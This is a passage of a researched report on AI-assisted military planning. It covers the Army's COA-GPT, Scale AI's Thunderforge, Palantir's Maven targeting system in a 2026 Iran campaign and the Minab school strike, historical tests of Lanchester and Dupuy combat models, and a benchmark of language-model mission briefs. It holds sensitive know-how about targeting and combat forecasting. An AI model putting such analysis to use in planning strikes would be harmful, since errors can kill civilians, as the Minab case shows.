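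One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine-made plans as "about 80% solutions". She meant they were a good starting point for people to improve, not that they had an 80% chance of working. Neither the Air Force nor Breaking Defense reports a probability of success for any plan or describes a live opponent who could react to one. Ohlund said none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the project's model for producing a plan that forces can carry out.

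### COA-GPT, Thunderforge and Chinese systems

In July 2026, the U.S. Army took COA-GPT, its experimental language-model planner, to Fort Irwin, California, as part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment. In the version the Army describes, leaders can draw on a shared map to show the software what they intend. Researchers can also replace components without rebuilding the system, which is useful when language models go out of date within months.

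The Army wants COA-GPT to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. The Army's account of the experiment, published on the last day, includes no planning times, grades for the plans or results from simulated battles. The Army calls COA-GPT a testbed and says researchers will use soldiers' feedback to refine it and to study which skills planners will need. The field trial shows that the Army wants soldiers to work with the program, but it adds no published evidence about the quality of the plans to what Goecks and Waytowich found in 2024.

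Thunderforge is a more direct attempt to attach probabilities to plans. It is a planning project by Scale AI, an American company that sells AI systems to governments. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the company's website, Tadross and Jonker (2026) write that software agents "will be designed to" run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight. The agents would test a plan's assumptions, and the commander would then base the decision on "probability-weighted analysis".

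If the software worked as described, it could produce a Monte Carlo estimate for each plan. But the post states an aim and reports no results. It also leaves open two questions that running thousands of simulations would not answer: how the simulations would choose the enemy's actions, and how the company would check a stated probability, such as 70%, against what happened.

Tadross and Jonker distinguish between capabilities that are promising but unproven and ones that are ready for missions, but they don't say which group the probability analysis belongs to. An independent evaluator could help settle this by recording the software's forecasts before a series of exercises against a live opponent and comparing them with the results.

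The same post claims that China is reorganizing its forces around "command brains" that would overwhelm an opponent's ability to make decisions. Tadross and Jonker offer no Chinese document, test or measurement to support this, and their company benefits if American officials believe the United States is falling behind. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes China among several countries whose armed forces use AI in targeting. But finding targets is a different task from evaluating plans, so this doesn't show that a Chinese system can assess many scenarios quickly. Even a demonstration of speed wouldn't show that the assessments were correct.

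### What Maven did in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the software company Palantir. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. It combined more than 150 kinds of data by 2026 and supported work from targeting to command, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

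Before the war, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which cited the Washington Post. For a given target, it could compare the available forces and present a commander with options, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reported that Maven also recommended weapons, taking into account stocks and past performance. After a strike, Maven helped analyse the results.

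The system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude was one part of a larger system, as Defense One (2026) pointed out, though press reports sometimes gave the impression that it was running the campaign. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump gave government agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Replacing Claude could change Maven's recommendations, so a record of how well they worked with Claude would not necessarily apply to the new model.

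Maven's ranking of targets is a score, but a target's rank doesn't show how likely a strike is to succeed or how much it would help win the war. Descriptions of Maven in Newsmax, Anews, the Los Angeles Times and The Decoder don't mention any estimate of the campaign's chance of success. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) likewise reports officials saying that Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons. Much about the system is secret, so such an estimate may exist, but these accounts provide no evidence of one.

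In the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that a conclusive victory eludes "even the most optimistic predictive models". But he names no model and does not say that Maven made such a prediction.

A system can predict the results of individual strikes well without predicting the outcome of the war. Suppose a campaign attacks 13,000 targets, and each strike independently has a 90% chance of destroying its target. The expected number destroyed is 11,700, and the actual number would almost certainly fall between 11,600 and 11,800. To estimate whether the enemy would then give up, planners would also need a model of how its leaders respond to losses.

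### The case for Maven

U.S. forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. Striking 1,000 targets also takes a great many aircraft, missiles and crews, so the software alone did not make this possible, but planners can't use those forces at full speed if they need days to prepare the targets.

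Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands U.S. forces in the Middle East, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that in past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and assessing how they fitted an operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they said, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

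AI also helped protect aircrews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited it with cutting the time to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 km/h covers about 270 km in 20 minutes and less than 1 km in three seconds. If those figures are right, a crew could learn of a missile battery before reaching it instead of long afterwards.

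Use of Maven within the armed forces has also grown, from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Using a single system can save staff from copying information between programs, which takes time and introduces errors.

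These are good reasons to think that Maven makes military work faster, but most of the evidence comes from officials who run or use the system, and user numbers don't measure the quality of its recommendations. In April, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven was performing in the war, Newsmax reported. The public accounts don't show how many of the 13,000 targets the planners had identified correctly.

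### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times, in an article based on Bloomberg's reporting, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Other counts differ, and O'Connor gives 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images indicate that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing the New York Times, adds that targeting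 officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school.

Staff entered the site into Maven with the old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The outdated record and the pressure to finish the target list quickly both contributed, and so may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

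Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm reduction teams by about 90%, and the team at Cooper's headquarters had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory, and officials could not say whether one would have caught the error.

Software that lets a force strike ten times as many targets in a day also produces ten times as many mistaken strikes, unless the records or the checks improve. If 99% of the records in a targeting database are correct, a list of 100 targets contains about one mistake, and a list of 1,000 contains about ten. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that after Minab, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These have reportedly caught some anomalies, but there are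 no public figures on how many they find or miss.

People can make such errors without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies existing military tasks. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters most, because otherwise the armed forces can't tell whether a tool is making things better or worse.

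A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the school and another on the same day were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The report is not binding. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by then, although officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said some personnel had known within hours that the school strike was American.

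The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. In July, lawmakers called for it to publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon intended to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. It had still not released them on 26 November, according to O'Connor. The account of Maven's role therefore rests largely on anonymous officials, and outsiders can't check it against the full report.

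### Striking targets and winning the war

Cooper said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. In late November, nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Whether the campaign had succeeded depended on the definition of success. Iran's capabilities could be much weaker, as Cooper claimed, even if Iran could still keep most tankers out of the strait.

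In July, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, according to sources cited by Axios. A program that measures progress by targets struck would show near-complete success, even though the enemy was still fighting and strikes on the few remaining targets were unlikely to end the war.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this argument to O'Connor. He said armed forces use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable military targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. In his view, leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and have been surprised when wars such as this one did not support that belief.

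Feldstein's description of the software fits the published accounts of what Maven does. His claim about what leaders believed is harder to confirm, because it concerns their private reasoning. They may have chosen the campaign for other reasons and used Maven only to carry it out. A supporter of Maven could also reply that nobody should expect a targeting system to decide a war's aims. If so, a large number of successful strikes is not evidence of a good overall plan.

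The disappointing result may also reflect the limits of air power. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed "yet again", even with the help of AI. If bombing alone seldom forces a government to give in, the campaign might also have failed with slower planning and without Maven. We can't tell from the war how much the software helped or harmed the overall effort, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

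Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has praised Maven's contribution to the strikes. But at the conference Harper covered, he said the department had underestimated how long past wars would last, and he questioned whether its supply chains could support months or years of fighting at the pace of the first 38 days. His office is now working on using data to prepare for wars of 90, 120 and 180 days.

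## How well do combat models predict real fighting?

A planning program can rank plans correctly only if its combat model predicts the fighting reasonably well. Analysts test combat models against history in two ways. In a fit, they set the model's constants using a battle's records, then measure how closely its output matches that same battle. In a prediction, they set the constants beforehand and compare the output with a battle that they did not use to set them. Commanders need accurate predictions, but many published tests are fits.

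### Lanchester's equations

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, set out the best-known equations for losses in battle in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Suppose two forces have strengths *x* and *y*, and every soldier can see and aim at the enemy. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -a\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -b\,x$$

The constant *a* is the number of *x* soldiers that each *y* soldier puts out of action per day, and *b* is the number of *y* soldiers that each *x* soldier puts out of action. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

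$$b\,x^2 - a\,y^2 = \text{constant}$$

Under the square law, *x* wins a fight to the end if *bx*² is larger than *ay*² at the start. Doubling a force's numbers therefore makes it four times as strong, while doubling its effectiveness only makes it twice as strong.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which red has twice as many units as green, but green's units are three times as effective. Strength is effectiveness times the square of the number of units, so red wins with 1 × 2² = 4 against green's 3 × 1² = 3. If green can fight red's force in two halves, one after the other, green wins and keeps about 58% of its units.

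Lanchester's linear law covers soldiers who fire into an area without seeing individual targets. A side's losses then depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's, because a crowded area gives the enemy more to hit. Strength is numbers times effectiveness, without squaring the numbers. In the same example, red has a strength of 2 and green has 3, so green wins without having to divide red's force. A program that uses the wrong law can pick the wrong winner even when it has the right figures for both forces.

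### One battle, three laws

J. H. Engel published the best-known test of the square law in 1954, using the American landing on Iwo Jima in February 1945. Stymfal repeated it with modern statistics in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (2022). The Americans started with 54,000 troops and added 6,000 on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth. The Japanese had 21,500 and no reinforcements.

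Engel's constants were 0.0544 for *a* and 0.0106 for *b*, so it took about 18 Japanese soldiers to cause one American casualty a day and about 94 Americans to cause one Japanese casualty a day. On the first day the Americans lose 0.0544 × 21,500, or about 1,170, and the Japanese lose 0.0106 × 54,000, or about 570. Subtracting these losses gives the strengths for the second day. When this is repeated for each day, with the reinforcements added, the calculated Japanese strength reaches zero on about day 36, and about 52,000 of the 73,000 Americans are still in action.

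Stymfal compared Engel's curve with the recorded American strength on each day and found an R² of 0.994. R² measures how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

This result is much less impressive as a prediction. Engel calculated *b* from the total Japanese losses over 36 days, so his model was bound to eliminate the Japanese at about the right time. He calculated *a* from American losses in the same way. That left only the shape of the curve to test, and only for the Americans, because no daily Japanese figures exist.

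Other laws also reproduce the American strength on Iwo Jima fairly closely, even though they assume different causes of losses. Stymfal found an R² of 0.90 for the linear law and 0.94 for a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own size but not on the number of enemies.

Daily strength is also easy to match. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 casualties on each of two days, and the real figures are 1,800 and 200. Both daily predictions are badly wrong, but the predicted strength at the end of the second day is right. Hartley (1990), in *Confirming the Lanchestrian Linear-Logarithmic Model of Attrition*, tested the square law against casualties on Iwo Jima instead of remaining strength and found an R² of only 0.48.

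### Kursk, the Ardennes and Korea

The records of Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943, give daily figures for both sides. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, counted only the units that were fighting and found an R² of 0.29 for Lanchester's square law and 0.62 for the linear law. The models he tried fitted worse when he counted every combat unit in the campaign. Before a battle, however, a planner doesn't know which units will end up fighting.

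Dinges also found that the best fit came from giving tanks, guns, armoured carriers and soldiers equal weight. A tank is clearly worth more than one soldier in a tank battle, so the best-fitting model can still misrepresent how the fighting worked.

Analysts have reached different conclusions from the same battle. Dinges recounts that Bracken (1995) used 10 of the 33 days of data on the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 and found that Lanchester's linear law fitted best. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. According to Lucas and Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), such disagreements arise because many versions of the equations fit about equally well, so small choices in handling the data can change which one fits best.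 None of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well.

Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that the square law did not fit the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War if its constants stayed the same throughout. It fitted when they split the campaign into three battles and chose new constants for each, but a much simpler model, in which casualties stayed constant within each battle, fitted just as well.

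MacKay concludes that the best-fitting version varies so much from battle to battle that this type of model is of little use for predicting a particular one. He still values it for teaching, because it makes people think about the effects of concentrating or dividing a force. Researchers continue to propose new versions, and *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tests one, again on Iwo Jima and Kursk.

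Hartley took a broader approach, looking for a pattern in the losses from 857 battles across several centuries and treating everything except troop numbers as random. The starting strengths accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in casualties, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is partly because an army of 100,000 can lose more people than a battalion can. The pattern may help to estimate average losses across many battles, but losses in any one battle could still fall within a wide range.

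He also "predicted" winners with a formula that compares the two sides' losses, allowing for their starting numbers. Attackers won 90% of the battles when its value was about −1 and 18% when it was about +1. Hartley states that this is not a forecast, because the formula uses the casualties from the battle itself, which a planner can't know beforehand.

### Force-ratio tables

Many planning tools, including the Swedish program, use tables of losses for each force ratio instead of equations.

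Adding up each side's combat value to get the ratio also causes errors. MacKay describes a common method that counts each tank as, for example, 30 soldiers, so that 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks make 1,600 units. The square law then gives a strength of 1,600² = 2.56 million. The correct strength is the total effectiveness, 1,600, multiplied by the actual number of soldiers and tanks, 1,020. This is about 1.63 million, so the common method overstates the force's strength by 57%.

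A single value for each weapon also does not account for what the weapon is fighting. An attack helicopter may beat a tank, the tank may beat an air-defence vehicle, and the air-defence vehicle may beat the helicopter, so no fixed set of values can describe all three fights.

Smaller forces have won many victories. According to Gallitelli, the analyst Joshua Epstein cited Austerlitz in 1805 and the German invasion of France in 1940 when he argued against simple counts of forces. The larger side might still win most of the time, so a few famous exceptions don't prove that ratios are useless. To find out, researchers would have to test the tables on a large sample of battles that weren't used to write them. In 1990, Hartley reported that nobody had validated any of the loss formulas in use, even though defence officials relied on them when buying weapons and negotiating arms reductions.

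### Dupuy's method

Trevor Dupuy, a retired U.S. Army colonel and military historian, tried to add what the ratios leave out. His Quantified Judgment Model multiplies a standard loss rate by factors for the size of the force, its mission, the force ratio, day or night, and special conditions (Lawrence, 1996, *How Attrition is Calculated in the QJM vs the TNDM*). Errors in the factors also multiply, so if five of them are each 10% too high, the estimated losses are 61% too high.

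Dupuy also gave forces a combat effectiveness value, which covers leadership, training, morale and other qualities that are hard to measure. A value of 1.2 raises the combat power calculated from a force's troops and weapons by 20%.

Lawrence (2017), in *Validating Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models*, lists the early tests.

| Date | Engagements | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 21 from the Second World War | 95% |
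| 1973 | The same 21, plus the 60 behind the original model | 93% |
| 1973–79 | 52 from the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 | Over 90% |
| 1979 | 66, of which 35 came from the earlier 81 | About 85% |

The evidence for these high rates is weaker than it looks. Lawrence suspects that the first two percentages count correct winners, and he thinks they describe the model after its designers had used the same tests to correct it. If so, the percentages partly reflect fitting rather than prediction. Dupuy's own organization ran the tests, which also weakens the evidence. If 95% means 20 correct out of 21, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 76%.

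The 1979 test mixed 35 old engagements with 31 new ones. If the model still predicted 93% of the old ones correctly, it must have predicted only about 76% of the new ones correctly to reach 85% overall. Lawrence's summary doesn't compare the model with a simple rule such as "the attacker wins". If attackers had won 75% of the new engagements, that rule would have done nearly as well on them as the model.

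The model predicted losses less accurately than it predicted winners. In the 1979 test, its error was up to 40% for casualties and about 80% for tanks. The tank error arose because the analysts had entered all armoured vehicles at the start but counted only tanks among the losses.

The Dupuy Institute, which continues his work and sells a later version of the model, ran a better test in 1996. It applied the model, without adjusting it beforehand, to 76 battalion-level engagements from the First World War to the 1980s. Dupuy had died the year before, so he could not influence the results. Lawrence, who evaluated them, worked for the institute but published the model's failures as well as its successes.

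*Validating A Combat Model (Part VIII)* (Lawrence, 1997) describes one failed prediction, for the battle of Tu-Vu in French Indochina. About 7,000 Viet Minh attacked 420 Moroccan defenders and won. The model predicted that the defenders would win, with 140 casualties for them and 208 for the attackers. The actual figures were 250 and 1,200. Lawrence then gave the Viet Minh a combat effectiveness value of 1.2, but the model still predicted the wrong winner.

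Rerunning a battle with a different value can help explain a mistake, but the second result is no longer a prediction. The same problem can affect later tests. In a 2005 test that included ten cases from Kursk, the institute used a combat effectiveness value of 2.5 for the Soviet forces. Partly because of the results, it chose 3.0 for a larger test on Kursk the following year. Three engagements appeared in both tests.

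Even with a well-tested model, the Dupuy Institute warns users to have less confidence in results for engagements shorter than one day or longer than three. Running the model for 12 hours instead of 24 halved the casualties and the distance advanced, but in real fighting these are rarely proportional to time.

### Detailed simulations and Biddle's critique

Detailed simulations represent each tank, gun or squad separately. The program works out what each one can see and whether it fires, then uses a random draw to decide whether it hits. This avoids adding different kinds of weapons together, but it needs far more data, including the position of every unit and the chance that each weapon hits each type of target.

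Few models of any type have passed a historical test. In 1997 The Dupuy Institute knew of only five attempts to validate models against real operations. In one, the Institute for Defense Analyses compared a detailed simulation with 73 Easting, a tank battle of the 1991 Gulf War. Lawrence says most of the combat models the Pentagon uses have never undergone validation. His institute sells a competing product, but Hartley, who worked on a study for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, had reached a similar conclusion about loss formulas.

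The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) describes a simulation of Korean War combat that came within 1 to 13% of the actual casualties when researchers made the simulated units follow the tactics that the real ones had used. The researchers already knew those tactics, but a planner would have to guess the enemy's and could not be sure that friendly troops would carry out their own.

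Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argues in *Military Power* (2004) that victory depends heavily on tactics. In his view, modern firepower is so deadly that troops survive mainly by using cover, spreading out, suppressing the enemy with fire and defending in depth. A force that does this well can withstand a larger or better-equipped opponent, and one that does it badly can suffer enormous losses. Counts of troops and weapons therefore explain outcomes poorly unless analysts also know how each side uses its forces.

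One of Biddle's cases is the German offensive of March 1918, which broke into the British lines in France after years in which attacks with broadly similar weapons and numbers had failed. Another is the British attack near Caen in July 1944, which could not break through a deep defence even though the British had far more tanks than the Germans, heavy bombers and control of the air. Anyone judging by numbers and technology alone would have expected the opposite result in both battles. Two battles can't show how much tactics usually matter, but Biddle also used statistics and simulations, including reruns of 73 Easting.

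Modellers can reply that their models can include tactics. The Korean simulation did so directly, and Dupuy's effectiveness value does so indirectly. Epstein's 1985 model was meant to allow for training, surprise, terrain and willingness to accept losses. Hartley instead treats such factors as chance and looks for averages over many battles. Biddle's evidence is therefore a stronger objection to models that contain only force size and weapons than to modelling in general.

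The harder problem is measuring leadership, morale and tactical skill. Gallitelli quotes a 1988 publication of the U.S. Congress, which argued that nobody can quantify these qualities and that Epstein's model therefore could not predict a real conflict. Analysts can estimate them after a battle by finding the values that would have produced the known result, but before a war they have to judge them from exercises, earlier wars and intelligence reports, any of which may be misleading.

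### The Gulf War: one bad forecast and one better one

Before the 1991 war with Iraq, the U.S. Third Army, which planned the American ground operations, forecast a six-month war with up to 20,000 Americans killed or wounded in the first five days of fighting. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020) reports that 519 were killed or wounded in the whole war and that the ground fighting ended after 100 hours.

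Anderson blames the overestimate of losses on the way planners used the Army's AirLand Battle doctrine. The Army had written that doctrine mainly with a Soviet attack in Europe in mind, so planners who applied it to Iraq in effect assumed a far more capable enemy than American troops met. The overestimate mattered because the Army gave medical support priority over combat power when it allocated supplies and transport.

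In December 1990, a month before the Gulf War, Dupuy gave Congress a forecast from the newer version of his model: 3,337 casualties and a war of 42 days. He could not have adjusted the forecast to fit the result. Lawrence calls it the most accurate public estimate of American casualties, and most of the others were about ten times as high.

Dupuy's model gave commanders a better forecast than the alternatives. It correctly predicted a short war with low losses, which the official forecast did not. But its casualty figure was more than six times too high. Its forecast of 42 days was almost exact if it included the bombing that began on 17 January, but ten times too long if it covered only the ground fighting. Dupuy's casualty estimate was also the lowest public one, in a war with surprisingly few casualties. Anyone who guessed low without a model would also have done well, so this one success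 can't show how much the method contributed.

### Kyiv in 2022

In early February 2022, General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, reportedly told lawmakers that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. Russian troops invaded on 24 February and reached the edge of Kyiv, but Ukrainian forces held the city. The Russians had withdrawn from the area by early April.

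Officials did not publish a combat model behind the estimate, so this counts as a failure of judgement rather than of any known program. The main mistake was underestimating Ukraine's will to fight. That March, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators he had been wrong to doubt it. Many analysts had also expected the Russian army to use its forces much more competently than it did. Long columns of its vehicles stalled on the roads north of Kyiv.

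Third Army overestimated how well the Iraqi defenders would fight in 1991, and American officials underestimated the Ukrainian defenders in 2022. Simply lowering the 2022 estimate to correct for the 1991 error would have made it less accurate.

### How many operations would a fair test need?

Suppose a tool claims that a certain kind of operation has an 80% chance of success, when the true chance is 60%. To detect this, an evaluator needs enough operations to rule out bad luck. Two common standards are a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a correct claim and an 80% chance of catching this particular false one. The approximate number of operations is

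$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.8 - 0.6}\right)^2 \approx 36$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. The square roots measure how much the success rate would vary by chance if the tool were right and if it were wrong. In 36 operations, the evaluator would expect about 29 successes if the claim were true and about 22 if the true chance of success were 60%.

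Smaller errors take many more operations to detect. An evaluator would need about 137 to tell a true 70% chance of success from a claimed 80%. Yet a 10-point error could easily change which plan a program recommends.

The operations must also be comparable and largely independent. Thirty-six attacks by the same division against the same demoralized enemy could owe their success to the same unusual cause, so they would provide much less evidence than 36 attacks in different campaigns. But attacks in different campaigns may differ too much to count as the same kind of operation. The 76 engagements in the 1996 test of Dupuy's model covered more than six decades, so a good average could hide poor results for modern fighting.

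Models change while researchers collect the data. In 1990 Dupuy updated his method of rating modern armoured vehicles, but the new formula undervalued Second World War armour by about 75% compared with other weapons of that war, so the institute had to keep the old formula for older battles. An armed force that updates its planning software every few months would have the same problem.

Uncertain historical records also make combat models hard to test. Hartley notes that historians disagree about the numbers, and that it is often unclear whether to count cooks or a reserve that never fought. Even for Iwo Jima, a well-documented battle, sources differ by about 2,000 on the size of the American force and 1,000 on the size of the Japanese force. To test a detailed simulation, researchers would also need to know which weapons each side lost and when.

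### From a weapon test to a campaign

Some numbers in a model are much easier to check. Engineers can fire the same type of anti-tank round at the same type of target 200 times. If 160 rounds hit, the estimated chance of a hit is 80%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. They can repeat the test at other ranges and in other weather.

Weapons perform worse in combat than on a test range because targets hide, move and shoot back, and crews are tired and frightened. Gallitelli cites the naval analyst Wayne Hughes, who found that before weapons are first used in war, people consistently overestimate how effective they will be. Planners should therefore treat a hit rate from a range as valid for the test conditions and expect a lower one in battle.

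Even a correct hit rate is not enough to predict how quickly a force will suffer losses. Engel's figure of one American casualty a day for every 18 Japanese soldiers could not have come from a rifle test. It depended on how often the defenders saw a target, chose to fire and survived to fire again, as well as on their caves and months of preparation.

A weapon's hit rate is usually more certain than the other probabilities a strike depends on. Suppose a missile has a tested 80% chance of hitting a command vehicle, but the chance that the launcher gets into position and the chance that the vehicle is where planners expect could each be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The strike's chance of success then lies between 20% and 65%, even if those two chances are independent and the 80% is exactly right. Test firings also cannot show whether destroying the vehicle would help win the campaign.

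## How far can a language model's judgement of a military situation be trusted?

Before a combat model can predict a battle, someone has to enter what the order requires, where the enemy is and which limits apply. In designs such as the one by Park and colleagues, a language model does much of the reading needed to supply this information. A planner can also skip the combat model and ask a language model how likely a plan is to succeed. Researchers have tested how well language models read a military situation, forecast events and predict an opponent's moves.

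### Reading the documents

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the step before a staff drafts its courses of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real places. Each came with ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence reports, lists of forces and legal annexes. The documents contained some unconfirmed reports and contradictory figures. The models had to turn each set, which could be as long as a short novel, into a brief of at most 3,000 words.

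The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, 1,100 for what a good brief should contain and 157 for mistakes it should avoid. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of all the requirements and 59% of those for content. These percentages measure the quality of the brief, not the probability of success, since a staff with a perfect brief can still choose a plan that fails.

The models did worse when they had to do more than repeat the text. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that called for inference. In a crisis over Cuba, for example, one requirement was to state that the president had declared a no-fly zone, which a model could copy. Another was to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. One brief by Claude Opus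 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and proposed releasing evidence of killings in another, but did not connect the two.

About 60% of the failures to meet a requirement were outright omissions, and only about 2% involved incorrect or unsupported content. The researchers sorted the failures by keyword, which left 28% unclassified. In the Cuban crisis, one document listed seven partner governments and what each had offered. The same Claude brief cited that paragraph three times but referred to the governments only as "willing regional partners", so a planner relying on it would not know which ones to call.

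The word limit caused some of the omissions. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by about 0.08 and GPT-5.4's by about 0.12, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. But commanders need short briefs, so choosing what to include is part of the job. Giving models more time to reason changed their scores by at most 0.08 and sometimes lowered them.

Briefs also contained an average of three to five of the listed mistakes, about two of them critical. One intelligence summary linked an event to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence, and a brief lost points if it presented the link as confirmed. Such mistakes were most common in the lists of known facts, where the models made 44% of the possible mistakes.

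### How a misread report changes the odds

Suppose analysts are 60% confident that an enemy brigade has left a river crossing. An attack there has an 80% chance of success if the brigade has gone and a 30% chance if it is still there. The overall chance is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. If the brief states as a fact that the brigade has left, the combat model starts with an empty crossing and the estimate rises to 80%. A plan to cross elsewhere, with a 65% chance of success, should rank first but now ranks second. Running the combat model more times would not reveal the error, because the crossing is empty in every run.

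Omissions from the brief can also make the estimate wrong. Suppose the attack also needs a neighbouring country's permission to fly over its territory, and there is a 70% chance of getting it. The 80% estimate should then be 56%, but it will stay at 80% if the brief leaves out the permission. An omission can also change the definition of success. If the order says to capture a port intact and the brief leaves out "intact", the simulation will count battles that wreck the port as successes. The models met 55% of the requirements for restating the mission.

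An officer can catch an overstatement in a brief by checking it against its source. Omissions are harder to catch because the brief has no sentence to check. Finding them means reading the original documents, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. Human staffs might miss just as much, in which case a model that produced an equally good brief in minutes would be very useful despite scoring only 62%. The benchmark's ten scenarios are also too few to reliably separate models with similar scores.

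The language model GPT-5.6 graded the briefs. To check its grades, four trained planners graded a sample of 190 items. They reached a majority verdict on 164 items, and the model's grades matched 78% of those verdicts. The planners often disagreed with each other, so a closer match was unlikely.

The grades for critical mistakes are the least certain. Of 22 such items, the planners' majority found the mistake in about two, and the model found it in about ten. If the planners were right, the benchmark may greatly overstate how often models make critical mistakes. The grading scheme may have caused some of the disagreement, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake. The researchers corrected thirteen items before the main test.

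Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge. Low scores for models working alone could help the company sell a planning system built around such models. But the researchers published the documents, requirements, briefs and grades, so outsiders can check the results.

### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. The model writes a number, such as 70%, the same way it writes any other text, and may not have calculated anything. The number can change with the wording of the question or from one attempt to the next, so researchers often average several answers.

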